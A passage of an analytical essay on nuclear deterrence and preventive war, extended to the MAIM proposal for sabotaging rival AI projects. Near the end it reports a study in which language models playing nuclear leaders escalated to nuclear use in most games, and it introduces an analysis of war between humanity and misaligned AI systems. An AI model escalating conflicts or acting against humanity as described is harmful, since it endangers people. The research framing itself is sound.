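An extreme threat that raises the estimate from 5% to 7% does not justify the attack, but a government that started at 10% would reach 14% and go ahead. If the war goes worse than expected and is worth only 60, the limit rises to 24%. Once the rival has a secure arsenal, a first strike is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival will attack exceeds 97%, as the fear test showed. This helps to explain why rivals are so often called undeterrable in arguments for attacking them before they have a bomb, as China, Iraq and Iran were, since that is when the least evidence is needed to make war look worthwhile.

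The calculation also assumes that calling a rival undeterrable has no effect on it. A government that does so openly gives the rival little reason to expect that restraint will keep it safe, and may make a deterrable rival behave like an undeterrable one.

Governments learn more easily from wrongly trusting deterrence than from fighting an unnecessary preventive war. Everyone can see a surprise attack, but a preventive war usually destroys the evidence of whether it was necessary. Iraq was unusual because the invaders could search the country afterwards and find that the weapons did not exist. Almost 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the war and the violence that followed.

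## Planning for a rival that may not be deterrable

A government can seldom establish whether threats and promises can restrain a hostile rival, but it has to choose its forces and policies anyway. Some precautions help either way. Others protect against a rival that can't be deterred but give a deterrable one more reason to attack, and strategists have argued about those since the 1960s.

### Tailoring threats to the rival

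In August 1941, the American official Dean Acheson assured President Roosevelt that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to bring "anything but disaster for his country". Faris explains in *Tailoring Deterrence* (2025) that Japanese leaders knew they might lose, but they thought American policy would ruin Japan even without a war, and they considered defeat more honourable than submission.

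Advocates of tailored deterrence want to avoid such mistakes by fitting each threat to what the rival values, fears and believes. This can help when the rival misunderstands a threat or can bear to lose what the threat endangers. But a better threat probably would not have deterred Japan in 1941. Washington would have had to make peace look better to Japan, perhaps by easing its oil embargo, or else prepare for the attack.

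To tailor deterrence, a government must constantly study foreign leaders and have weapons that can reach whatever each of them values, including well-protected bunkers. In *A Colloquy on "Tailoring" Nuclear Deterrence*, Ford and Payne (2026) debate how far a government can take this approach. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, introduced the idea to American nuclear commanders in 1993, and Christopher Ford is a former assistant secretary of state.

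Ford accepts the principle of tailoring but sees practical limits. Nobody can know a foreign leadership in as much detail as close tailoring requires, so some assumptions about it will be wrong, and planners can't tell which ones. Leaders also change faster than arsenals can. After the Cold War, the United States cut its weapons and factories to match a much milder threat, and it now struggles to expand them. Two new production lines for plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, will together make 80 a year, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 a year at the Cold War peak. The United States also has only one arsenal to deter both Russia and China, which Ford compares to making a single suit for several people.

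He therefore recommends that the government tailor its statements and its plans for using weapons to each rival, but not the size of its arsenal. The arsenal should be larger and more flexible than any one rival seems to require, a policy he calls "supersufficiency".

In *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring*, Payne (2026) agrees that knowledge of a rival will always be incomplete. He thinks studying the rival is still worthwhile, partly because it may give a state time to prepare something else if no threat will work. He argues that deterrence requires some "space" in a rival's decision-making to step back, and that some leaders have had none, such as Hitler when he reoccupied the Rhineland in 1936 and Korechika Anami, the Japanese war minister, in 1945.

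These examples are weaker than they look. France had given Hitler little reason to expect a fight over the Rhineland, so nobody had seriously tried to deter him in that case. Anami asked whether it would not be wondrous for Japan to be "destroyed like a beautiful flower", but he obeyed the emperor's decision to surrender and then killed himself. But Payne's advice would be sound if even a few leaders could not be deterred, and Hitler probably could not be in the last weeks of his life.

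Ford and Payne disagree about whether the United States has ever tailored its deterrence thoroughly. Payne sees tailoring in American policy from the 1970s onwards. Ford knows of no case in which Washington worked out what a rival most feared losing, changed its forces and plans to threaten that, and told the rival so. Both still favour a larger and more varied arsenal than a simple threat against cities would require.

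China may see a surplus that the United States considers prudent as a first-strike force. Ford acknowledges in a note that rivals who keep adjusting to each other can set off a dangerous spiral, and that a third power makes this more likely. He gives the problem little weight in his main argument, and the only clear limit he puts on the surplus is what the country can afford.

Tailoring threats to what enemy leaders value can also undermine assurance. If a government concludes that those leaders care most about their own lives and power, it will target them. The leaders may then expect an attempt to kill them whatever they do, and they may give junior officers authority to launch.

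### Assurance

Assurance works on a rival that might attack because it expects waiting to leave it worse off. It costs little money but usually requires a government to give up some freedom of action.

Arms control can help reassure each side that the other is not preparing a disarming strike, through treaties that limit missiles and allow inspections. In *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, Woolf (2026) traces the practice back to 1963, when Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link to reduce the danger of war by accident or miscalculation. Agreements in the 1970s limited missile launchers and missile defences, and later ones cut the number of deployed warheads.

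The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on American and Russian forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted in Schneider's *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (2026), argued that an extension would have bound only the United States, because Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023. He also argued that a new treaty had to reflect the rise of China.

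As Rubio's objection illustrates, assurance can fail when a rival benefits from a government's promise but breaks its own. The government can reduce this danger by choosing promises that leave it safe even if the rival cheats. For example, it might limit the missiles best suited to destroying enemy silos while keeping enough submarines at sea to retaliate. Such a promise would not stop an undeterrable rival, but it would give that rival little advantage.

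### Outside mediation

A mediator can carry messages between governments that refuse to talk, and can sometimes solve a commitment problem by holding what each side has promised until both have delivered. In January 1981, Iran and the United States did not trust each other to complete a deal over 52 American hostages, so the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. Algeria released the money after the hostages left Iran.

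Mediation can also help leaders who would lose too much by being seen to give way. In December 1978, Argentina's military government was about to attack Chile over three small islands at the tip of South America. The generals could hold back more easily at the Pope's request than at Chile's, and they accepted mediation by John Paul II instead of attacking. The two countries signed a treaty in 1984.

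Neither method would dissuade a rival that wanted the war itself, and a rival that was stalling could use the talks to prepare. Mediators also have little power to protect a state that disarms. In 2015, Russia removed most of Iran's enriched uranium under the nuclear agreement, but it could not stop the United States from leaving that agreement three years later. Mediation is still worth trying in most cases, provided the government keeps its forces ready while it talks.

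### Denial, resilience and preventive attack

Denial and resilience can protect a country from a rival that does not care about punishment. Eliason and Lynch note in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm* that denial has historically been more reliable than punishment, but that nuclear weapons reverse this because even a few warheads that get through cause a catastrophe.

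The size of the rival's arsenal therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a missile shield stops 80% of incoming warheads. If a small nuclear state fires 10, about 2 get through and most of the defending country survives, but if a large one fires 600, about 120 get through.

The United States is trying to build a much larger shield, called Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. The Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion for it in its 2027 budget (Arms Control Association, 2026). By August 2026, all twelve companies competing to supply the space-based interceptors had passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests were due in 2027 and 2028. Eliason and Lynch warn that the attempt could put Russia's and China's ability to retaliate in doubt for a time, whether or not the system ever works.

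Resilience means being able to absorb an attack and recover. Shelters, food stocks, backup power and dispersed government offices save lives whatever the rival's motives, and they also help in earthquakes and epidemics. These measures threaten nobody directly, although a rival may read a sudden evacuation of cities as a sign that an attack is coming. Their main weakness is that they do little for people close to a nuclear explosion, so a rival with hundreds of warheads could still destroy most of what a modern country needs to function.

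A preventive attack is meant to remove the danger before the rival can retaliate. It is most appealing against a state that seems undeterrable and does not yet have a nuclear weapon, but the earlier calculations showed how easily such a judgement can be wrong. Even a successful attack may only postpone the problem, as the two rounds of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites within eight months suggest. If the rival already has a secure second strike, a preventive attack causes the nuclear war the attacker wanted to avoid.

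### Presidential Directive 59 and the dispute over fighting a nuclear war

If deterrence fails, a country can try to limit the damage by destroying the enemy's weapons before launch, intercepting them in flight or disabling them by other means. Ford distinguishes damage limitation from two other purposes that nuclear forces may serve. Deterring an all-out attack may take only a modest force that can survive and retaliate, while preventing a limited war from escalating takes more varied weapons, including smaller ones. Damage limitation usually takes the most weapons, because it requires hitting as many of the enemy's launchers as possible. Ford argues for it on the grounds that a country in an all-out nuclear war would rather be hit by part of an arsenal than by all of it.

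Other strategists would rather rely on mutual vulnerability. They think neither side can win a nuclear war, so preparing for victory wastes money and frightens the rival. American policy in the 1960s leaned this way in public. Officials judged whether the arsenal was adequate by "assured destruction", the ability to kill up to a third of the Soviet population in retaliation.

It was unclear what a president would do after a smaller attack. In January 1974, President Nixon signed a memorandum, associated with his defence secretary James Schlesinger, that called for plans for the limited use of nuclear weapons. Planners were to spare some valuable targets, such as centres of Soviet leadership, so that the threat to destroy them would give Moscow a reason to stop.

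In *Deterrence*, Amadae (2015) describes how President Carter came to extend this policy. Carter entered office hoping to reduce nuclear arsenals to what retaliation required, but in 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59, which committed the United States to prepare for a nuclear war that might last weeks or months. A White House paper from that March called for a credible ability to fight a general war "of any plausible scope or duration". Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, explained that American forces should be able to cripple the military and political power of the Soviet state, not only its industry and people. Internal documents show that civilians remained among the targets.

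Brian Auten, whose book on Carter's defence policy Amadae discusses, argues that Carter changed his mind because his team learned from experience how the Soviet Union behaved. Amadae gives more weight to Schlesinger's ideas and to game theory. Strategists who accepted a strict version of rational choice could not explain why anyone would believe a threat of massive retaliation, and Carter's moral scruples made it even harder to imagine him ordering the killing of millions of civilians. A plan to fight and prevail seemed more believable because it gave a reason to use the weapons. Payne regards the directive as an early case of tailoring, because Carter's officials had concluded that Soviet leaders valued their political control and their armed forces above all.

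Amadae thinks the policy was a mistake, because no superpower could dominate another that had a secure second strike. She also argues that the policy's logic depended on treating the contest as a Prisoner's Dilemma. By the late 1960s both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike, and in her view that had already removed the temptation to attack a peaceful rival.

Her argument goes too far when applied to an all-out attack. In the running example, only about a 12% chance of retaliation was enough to prevent one, so the threat could work even if the president had no rational plan for victory. The case for limited options is better when the attack is limited, since few rivals would expect a president to destroy the world over a border province. But assuming that such a war would stay limited is a large gamble. Brown himself said publicly in 1980 that a limited nuclear exchange would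 very probably grow into a full-scale war.

Threatening the Soviet leadership had another drawback, because ending the war would require someone in Moscow who was alive and in touch with the missile forces. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union completed Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders even if an attack had killed its leaders. Soviet planners probably had several reasons for building it, but an obvious one was fear of losing their leaders in a first strike.

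### The damage-limitation dilemma

If a rival is undeterrable, a government will want forces that reduce the damage from the rival's attack. If the rival is deterrable, the same forces may make it fear that the government is planning to strike first, which makes peace harder to sustain under the fear test. The government has to decide whether to acquire these forces without knowing which kind of rival it faces.

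Suppose an attack by the rival costs 100 points if the government relies on retaliation only. An undeterrable rival is certain to attack during the years the government is planning for. A deterrable one attacks 1% of the time, through error or panic. If u is the chance that the rival is undeterrable, the expected loss is

100 × (u + 0.01(1 − u)) = 1 + 99u.

Now suppose that damage limitation cuts the cost of an attack to 40. The deterrable rival becomes more nervous, keeps its missiles ready to launch at short notice, and attacks 5% of the time. The expected loss is

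40 × (u + 0.05(1 − u)) = 2 + 38u.

This loss is smaller if 61u is greater than 1, so damage limitation is worthwhile once the chance that the rival is undeterrable exceeds about 1.6%. If damage limitation reduces the harm from an attack only to 90, the expected loss is 4.5 + 85.5u, and the threshold rises to 3.5/13.5, or about 26%.

| Chance that the rival is undeterrable | Expected loss with retaliation only | With damage limitation that cuts the cost to 40 | With damage limitation that cuts the cost to 90 |
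|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 7% | 7.9 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| 30% | 30.7 | 13.4 | 30.2 |

If 5% of hostile rivals are undeterrable to begin with, the estimated chance that a rival is undeterrable after making an extreme threat is 7%. At 7%, damage limitation is clearly worthwhile if it is effective and clearly harmful if it is weak. If only one leader in a thousand would put a cause above national survival, as in the earlier guess, relying on the threat of retaliation alone is better than either effective or weak damage limitation.

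The general rule is that damage limitation pays if

u/(1 − u) > (bD − aL)/(L − D).

L is the loss from an attack if the state relies only on retaliation, and D is the loss if it also has damage limitation. A deterrable rival attacks with probability a without damage limitation and probability b with it. The right side compares the extra loss from making a deterrable rival more nervous with the lives and cities saved if an attack comes.

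Effective damage limitation also weakens the case for a preventive attack. Suppose a preventive attack would mean a loss of 20 points and remove the danger for good. It would be better than relying on retaliation if the chance that the rival was undeterrable exceeded about 19%. If the government could reduce its loss from an attack by the rival to 40 points, that chance would have to exceed about 47%. A government with some protection can therefore more safely wait and learn more about its rival.

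### What each side disputes in the numbers

Supporters of damage-limiting forces think saving even part of the population is worth a great deal. Opponents reply that the first hundred warheads would do most of the harm, so stopping the next several hundred might hardly matter. They also point to Kent's finding that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any defence for less than the defence cost. If a rival answers by building more weapons, the harm from retaliation may climb from 40 back towards 90, while the rival remains just as nervous.

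The timing of the attack also makes a large difference. If the rival with 600 warheads fires them all first, about 120 get through the shield that stops 80%. If the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 90% of the warheads, the rival can fire only 60, and about 12 get through. The rival will see that the shield is worth far more to a government that strikes first. An undeterrable rival that strikes first will also have emptied many of the silos the defender hoped to destroy. To keep the number near 12, the defender therefore has to act on warning of an attack, and the warning may be false.

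The case for damage limitation depends on how much more nervous it makes a deterrable rival. If that rival's chance of attacking rises to 20% instead of 5%, damage limitation that cuts the loss from a war to 40 reduces the expected loss only when the chance of an undeterrable rival exceeds about 10%. If the rival is certainly deterrable, the same damage limitation breaks even when the rival's chance of attacking rises from 1% to 2.5%. Supporters argue instead that a rival is less likely to challenge a government that could survive a war, because that government's promise to defend its allies is more believable. If the deterrable rival's chance of attacking stayed at 1%, damage limitation would reduce the expected loss in every case, and the only question would be whether it was worth the money.

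No nuclear state has launched an all-out attack on another, so nobody can tell from the evidence whether a particular weapon raised the risk of such an attack, say from 1% to 5%, or lowered it.

Payne concludes from history that the United States must prepare for the real possibility of a rival that cannot be deterred. His critics can answer that no nuclear-armed government has yet chosen its own destruction. Both views are consistent with a 0.5% chance of facing such a rival and with a 5% chance, and the choice between retaliation and damage limitation can change within that range.

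The formula leaves out the financial cost of the forces. If building them costs the equivalent of 1 point, the thresholds rise from 1.6% to about 3.3% and from 26% to about 33%.

The answer may differ from one rival to another. A shield might cut the damage from a state with a few dozen warheads to 40 or less, but cut the damage from a state with thousands only to 90 or more. A planner could reasonably limit damage from the small arsenal and rely on the threat of retaliation against the large one. But a medium-sized power might see the same interceptors as a threat to its own ability to retaliate. China has complained for years that American defences against North Korea could be used in this way. The government can reduce the problem by keeping such defences few and basing them where they can stop only the small rival's missiles, but it gives up some protection.

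### American planning for two nuclear rivals

The United States now faces this choice with two large nuclear rivals at once. China is expanding its arsenal quickly, and Russia's forces are no longer under treaty limits. Damage limitation gets harder with each new target. If planners assign two warheads to every enemy silo, they need 600 more warheads when a rival digs 300 new silos, even if some are empty.

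American officials describe their aims mostly in terms of deterrence. In a March 2026 statement to Congress, Robert Kadlec, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that nuclear forces must be "robust enough to deter both peers simultaneously", even during a major conventional war with one of them (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). He added that the arsenal's role is "not to fight and win a nuclear war" but to stop China from escalating or from using nuclear threats to make the United States accept a quick conquest (National Institute for Public Policy, *Documentation 6.2*, 2026).

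Analysts with the same aim reach different conclusions. Amato (2026), in *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START*, calls for about 2,400 deployed warheads in the near term, compared with the 1,550 that New START allowed. Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, argues that counting warheads is not enough, since a force able to retaliate massively may still lack believable options for a regional war. Rose Gottemoeller, who favoured keeping the treaty's limits informally, told the Senate that facing a rapid Russian build-up alongside China's would harm American security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Russia could expand quickly by adding warheads to its existing missiles.

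The Trump administration appears to be choosing regional options over a larger damage-limiting force. On 5 August 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, previewed a review of nuclear strategy. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), Colby wanted "rationally employable, limited options" that could keep a war from escalating. He said neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other, because each had nuclear weapons. This came close to accepting the mutual vulnerability with China that the United States had long refused to acknowledge. NBC News reported that the review would also put less emphasis on damage limitation.

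Colby's reasoning echoes the 1980 dispute. He worried that a president with only large-scale options would refuse to use them, so an enemy could use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war without fear. Correll said more varied weapons were meant to make any adversary less willing to do so. Ankit Panda, an analyst quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), thinks the administration has postponed the question of limiting damage from Russia and China at the same time but has not abandoned damage limitation against either one.

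Both sides of the older dispute have criticised the plan. Supporters of superiority argue that threats of small nuclear strikes are believable only if the United States would also come out ahead in a larger war, because the enemy would otherwise escalate. The Arms Control Association welcomes the chance to avoid a race in long-range weapons but fears that limited options offer "cheaper deterrence at greater risk of uncontrolled escalation". Colby and Correll said that American policy on when to use nuclear weapons would not change. That policy still allows first use in an emergency.

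Limited options could help deter a rival that doubts the United States would respond to a small attack, but they would do little against one that no threat could stop. If the reports are accurate, Washington is accepting more exposure to an undeterrable Russia or China so that a deterrable one has less reason to fear a disarming strike. By the invented numbers, that is the right choice if damage limitation would save little against arsenals of this size, which becomes more likely each year as China's forces grow.

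Congress may push the other way. It has paid for reopening submarine missile tubes that the United States had closed, and has told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on American land-based missiles. The extra weapons would be useful for damage limitation whether or not the new strategy endorsed it. Colby said the review would not be published, so Russian and Chinese planners will have to judge American intentions largely from the forces they can see.

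## Applying the same checks to threats against rival AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using deterrence to stop any state from winning a race to superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps by inventing weapons that disarm its nuclear rivals. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to success, and the prospect of sabotage should discourage states from trying.

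The attacks would escalate from spying and covert interference with the training of AI models to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without human researchers. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain in advance what would provoke them, allow inspections, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack need not kill civilians.

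MAD threatens retaliation against a state that attacks, while MAIM threatens sabotage against a state that is still building its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They compare MAIM to American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme and argue that it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because the Cold War peace relied on secure second strikes, whereas MAIM requires both sides' AI projects to stay vulnerable.

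### Whether sabotage can stop a project

Suppose a state gets 100 points if it develops AI without trying to dominate anyone, 300 if it wins dominance, and 60 if it tries and loses its data centres to sabotage. If d is the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, trying is worth 300 − 240d on average. The threat of sabotage deters the state only if d is above 83%.

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers who notice a corrupted model can restore an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Data centres vary more in their equipment and owners, and operators could switch off the power before an attack spread. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United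 States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

However, a delay may be enough if the race is close. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticise MAIM partly because the United States and China seem to be only months apart, which makes a decisive lead less likely. But a six-month delay could eliminate a lead that short. The delay would have to slow the leader more than its rival, and mutual sabotage might not do that.

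Hendrycks and Khoja reply that more forceful attacks would work. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In an earlier RAND commentary, Mazarr and two colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

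Suppose a government expects a rival's AI project to leave it dominated. If peace is worth 100 points, being dominated 0, and nuclear war 1,000 points less than peace, the government would accept up to a 10% risk of nuclear war to stop the project. That is about 20 times the risk it would accept to win a border province worth 5 points. Its threat is therefore quite believable if it really expects to be dominated, but its willingness to risk war also makes the threat dangerous.

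The comparison with Iran also looks worse for MAIM now that a second, larger war has followed the strikes of June 2025. And unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

### Whether either side can see enough to avoid a mistake

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM could lead a state to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Satellites and spies can track chips, computing power and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts at many laboratories. More spying may not reassure either side, since agents sent to watch a rival's research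 can also steal it.

An invented example shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80% of the years when a rival is close and in 10% of the years when none is. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm would be right about 30% of the time.

Suppose also that sabotage always works but the attacker loses 20 points through retaliation and reduced trade, while it would lose 100 if it were dominated. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 20%. A rational government would act on the alarm, although the alarm would be false about 70% of the time. If the government could attack only with an open missile strike and would lose 40 points by doing so, it would wait for better evidence. If better intelligence cut false alarms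 to 2% of the quiet years, an alarm would be right 68% of the time, and even a missile strike would be worthwhile.

Each government also has to consider what the other fears. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state expects its rival to attack as soon as the state seems close to success, so it attacks first. Covert sabotage makes the fear test harder to pass because a state loses little by using it on a peaceful rival.

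Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They expect inspections to improve visibility, and they think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also argue that red lines can work without being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test that threshold.

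They are right that states would worry about each other's projects in any case. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare attacks and announce that they may use them, which could turn a worry into a crisis. Abecassis also points out that the plan for inspections is circular, because a state would threaten sabotage to obtain them but would need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He prefers earlier red lines that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, even though these would delay some of AI's benefits.

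### Whether a winner could promise not to use its lead

A state that falls behind might accept its rival's victory if it trusted the rival to share the benefits. But the commitment problem is unusually severe here, because a state that could dominate all others could break any promise without being punished. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

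In the nuclear example, a government held back if it saw even a 6% chance that its rival would leave it alone. Here, sabotaging a rival leaves a government with 80 of its 100 points. If it is certain that the rival will win unless sabotaged, it will hold back only if it sees at least an 80% chance that the winner will treat it well.

Trust can partly make up for poor intelligence. Suppose an alarm is right 30% of the time, but the government thinks the winner would exploit its lead in only half of those cases. The chance of domination is then 15%, below the 20% at which sabotage is worthwhile, so the government waits. Anything that makes the winner's promise not to exploit its lead more believable makes a mistaken attack less likely. For example, states might share control of the most powerful systems or train them to refuse orders to subjugate other countries, but rivals would need a way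 to check that the training had worked.

Holding back also does not protect a state from a rival that loses control of its AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives. If π is the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the victim, D the damage from retaliation and I the attacker's losses from the attempt itself, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at 5 and D at 160, the prize must be worth more than 1,490 points when π is 10%, but only about 23 when π is 90%. In the paper's model of the AI race, the side that waits has no second strike. It is dominated if the leader succeeds and ruined if the leader loses control of its AI.

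This comparison assumes that the leader's advantage covers every kind of power, including the ability to neutralise nuclear weapons. If the side that fell behind could retaliate with nuclear weapons from submarines, the leader would still have a reason to leave it alone. Those weapons could then give the weaker side some of the assurance that the leader's promise could not.

MAIM is meant to avoid the problem by preventing anyone from winning. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual vulnerability will push states towards inspections and enforceable agreements. They concede that escalation is unavoidable without cooperative measures, and that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their models.

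### Whether the prize is too large for any threat

Some critics argue that no threat of sabotage could outweigh the chance of winning permanent security and enormous wealth. In a RAND commentary, Mazarr and his colleagues add that a state would lose its AI project whether it gave up voluntarily or suffered an attack, so it might as well try. The table shows the minimum probability of successful sabotage needed to deter a state that gets 100 points by not trying.

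| Value of winning | Sabotage costs only the project (a failed attempt is worth 100) | Sabotage also destroys data centres (60) | Sabotage leads to war (−50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 83% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

If RAND's analysts are right that a state is no worse off trying and failing to build advanced AI than holding back, the threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage is certain to work. A threat of war deters more effectively but is harder to believe. Abecassis expects MAIM to drift toward such threats, from denying a rival advanced AI to punishing its whole country.

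Treating the prize as unlimited takes the argument too far, because any chance of winning it would then justify any risk, including nuclear war, and no state could ever be deterred from anything that might lead to it. Governments often turn down gambles with a good average result when the likely outcome is a heavy loss, and Abecassis acknowledges that such caution could help MAIM.

The race could also end in disaster for the winner. Suppose winning is worth 1,000 points, but there is a 30% chance that the AI escapes control and the winner loses 1,000 instead. The attempt is then worth 400 on average, and sabotage that destroys data centres needs an 88% chance of success to deter it, instead of 96%. At a 45% chance of losing control, the attempt would be worth only 100, the same as not trying, and no threat would be necessary. Evidence that superintelligence is hard to control might therefore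 do more to restrain a government than a better cyberweapon would.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response. Even if it did, they argue, the threat would force it to spend money protecting its project and steer it away from the riskiest methods. They add that a state that kept hardening its data centres and refusing to talk would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, but slowing a rival that has already ignored the threat is not deterrence.

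### What RAND's analysts propose instead

Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single breakthrough will let one state dominate the others. Under his alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would protect their own AI industries and infrastructure by hiding, dispersing and defending them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry and draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War rivalry.

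Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against some of this hardening because it could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Which side is right depends largely on how AI develops. If a lead of a few months can become permanent, well-protected projects would leave a state with no way to stop its rival short of war. If leads are temporary, protection removes the temptation to attack, and sabotage would create an unnecessary danger. If a recursion takes only days, neither policy leaves much time to respond.

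So far, governments have behaved more as Mazarr expects. He reports that American officials assume they are ahead, and that most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. But he warns that this could change if one side came to believe a decisive threshold was near.

An AI race could also make existing disputes more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a state that wanted to slow its rival's AI progress would have another reason to fight over the island.

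### Nuclear crises played by language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London (not the former Pentagon official Keith Payne) tested how AI systems behave in a nuclear crisis by having language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

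On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

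Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game and rarely used nuclear weapons in them, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won 75% of those. This fits the argument that a government has little reason to hold back once it expects to lose everything. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

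We cannot infer from the games how often states would use nuclear weapons. The Berlin crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, the Chinese-Soviet clashes of 1969, Kargil and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 all ended without nuclear use. If real crises led to nuclear use 95% of the time, the chance of all five ending without it would be about three in ten million. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that the historical record is too short to show how fragile the taboo on nuclear weapons is. The short record cannot explain so large a gap between the games and history.

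The design of the games probably explains much of the difference. A model loses nothing when its imaginary country is destroyed, and every game had a winner. The instructions described one leader as inclined to take risks, and some scenarios presented an opportunity that might not come again. The models may have played as though the payoffs W and S were much less bad than they would be for a government.

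Such games are more useful for testing AI systems that might advise governments. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have wrongly expected it to be cautious under a deadline. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Researchers can also use the games to find ideas to check against history, such as whether deadlines make leaders more willing to escalate.

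### War between humans and advanced AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between humanity and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. Weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. Goldstein thinks the systems he considers could fight without a government of their own, as rebels do in a civil war.

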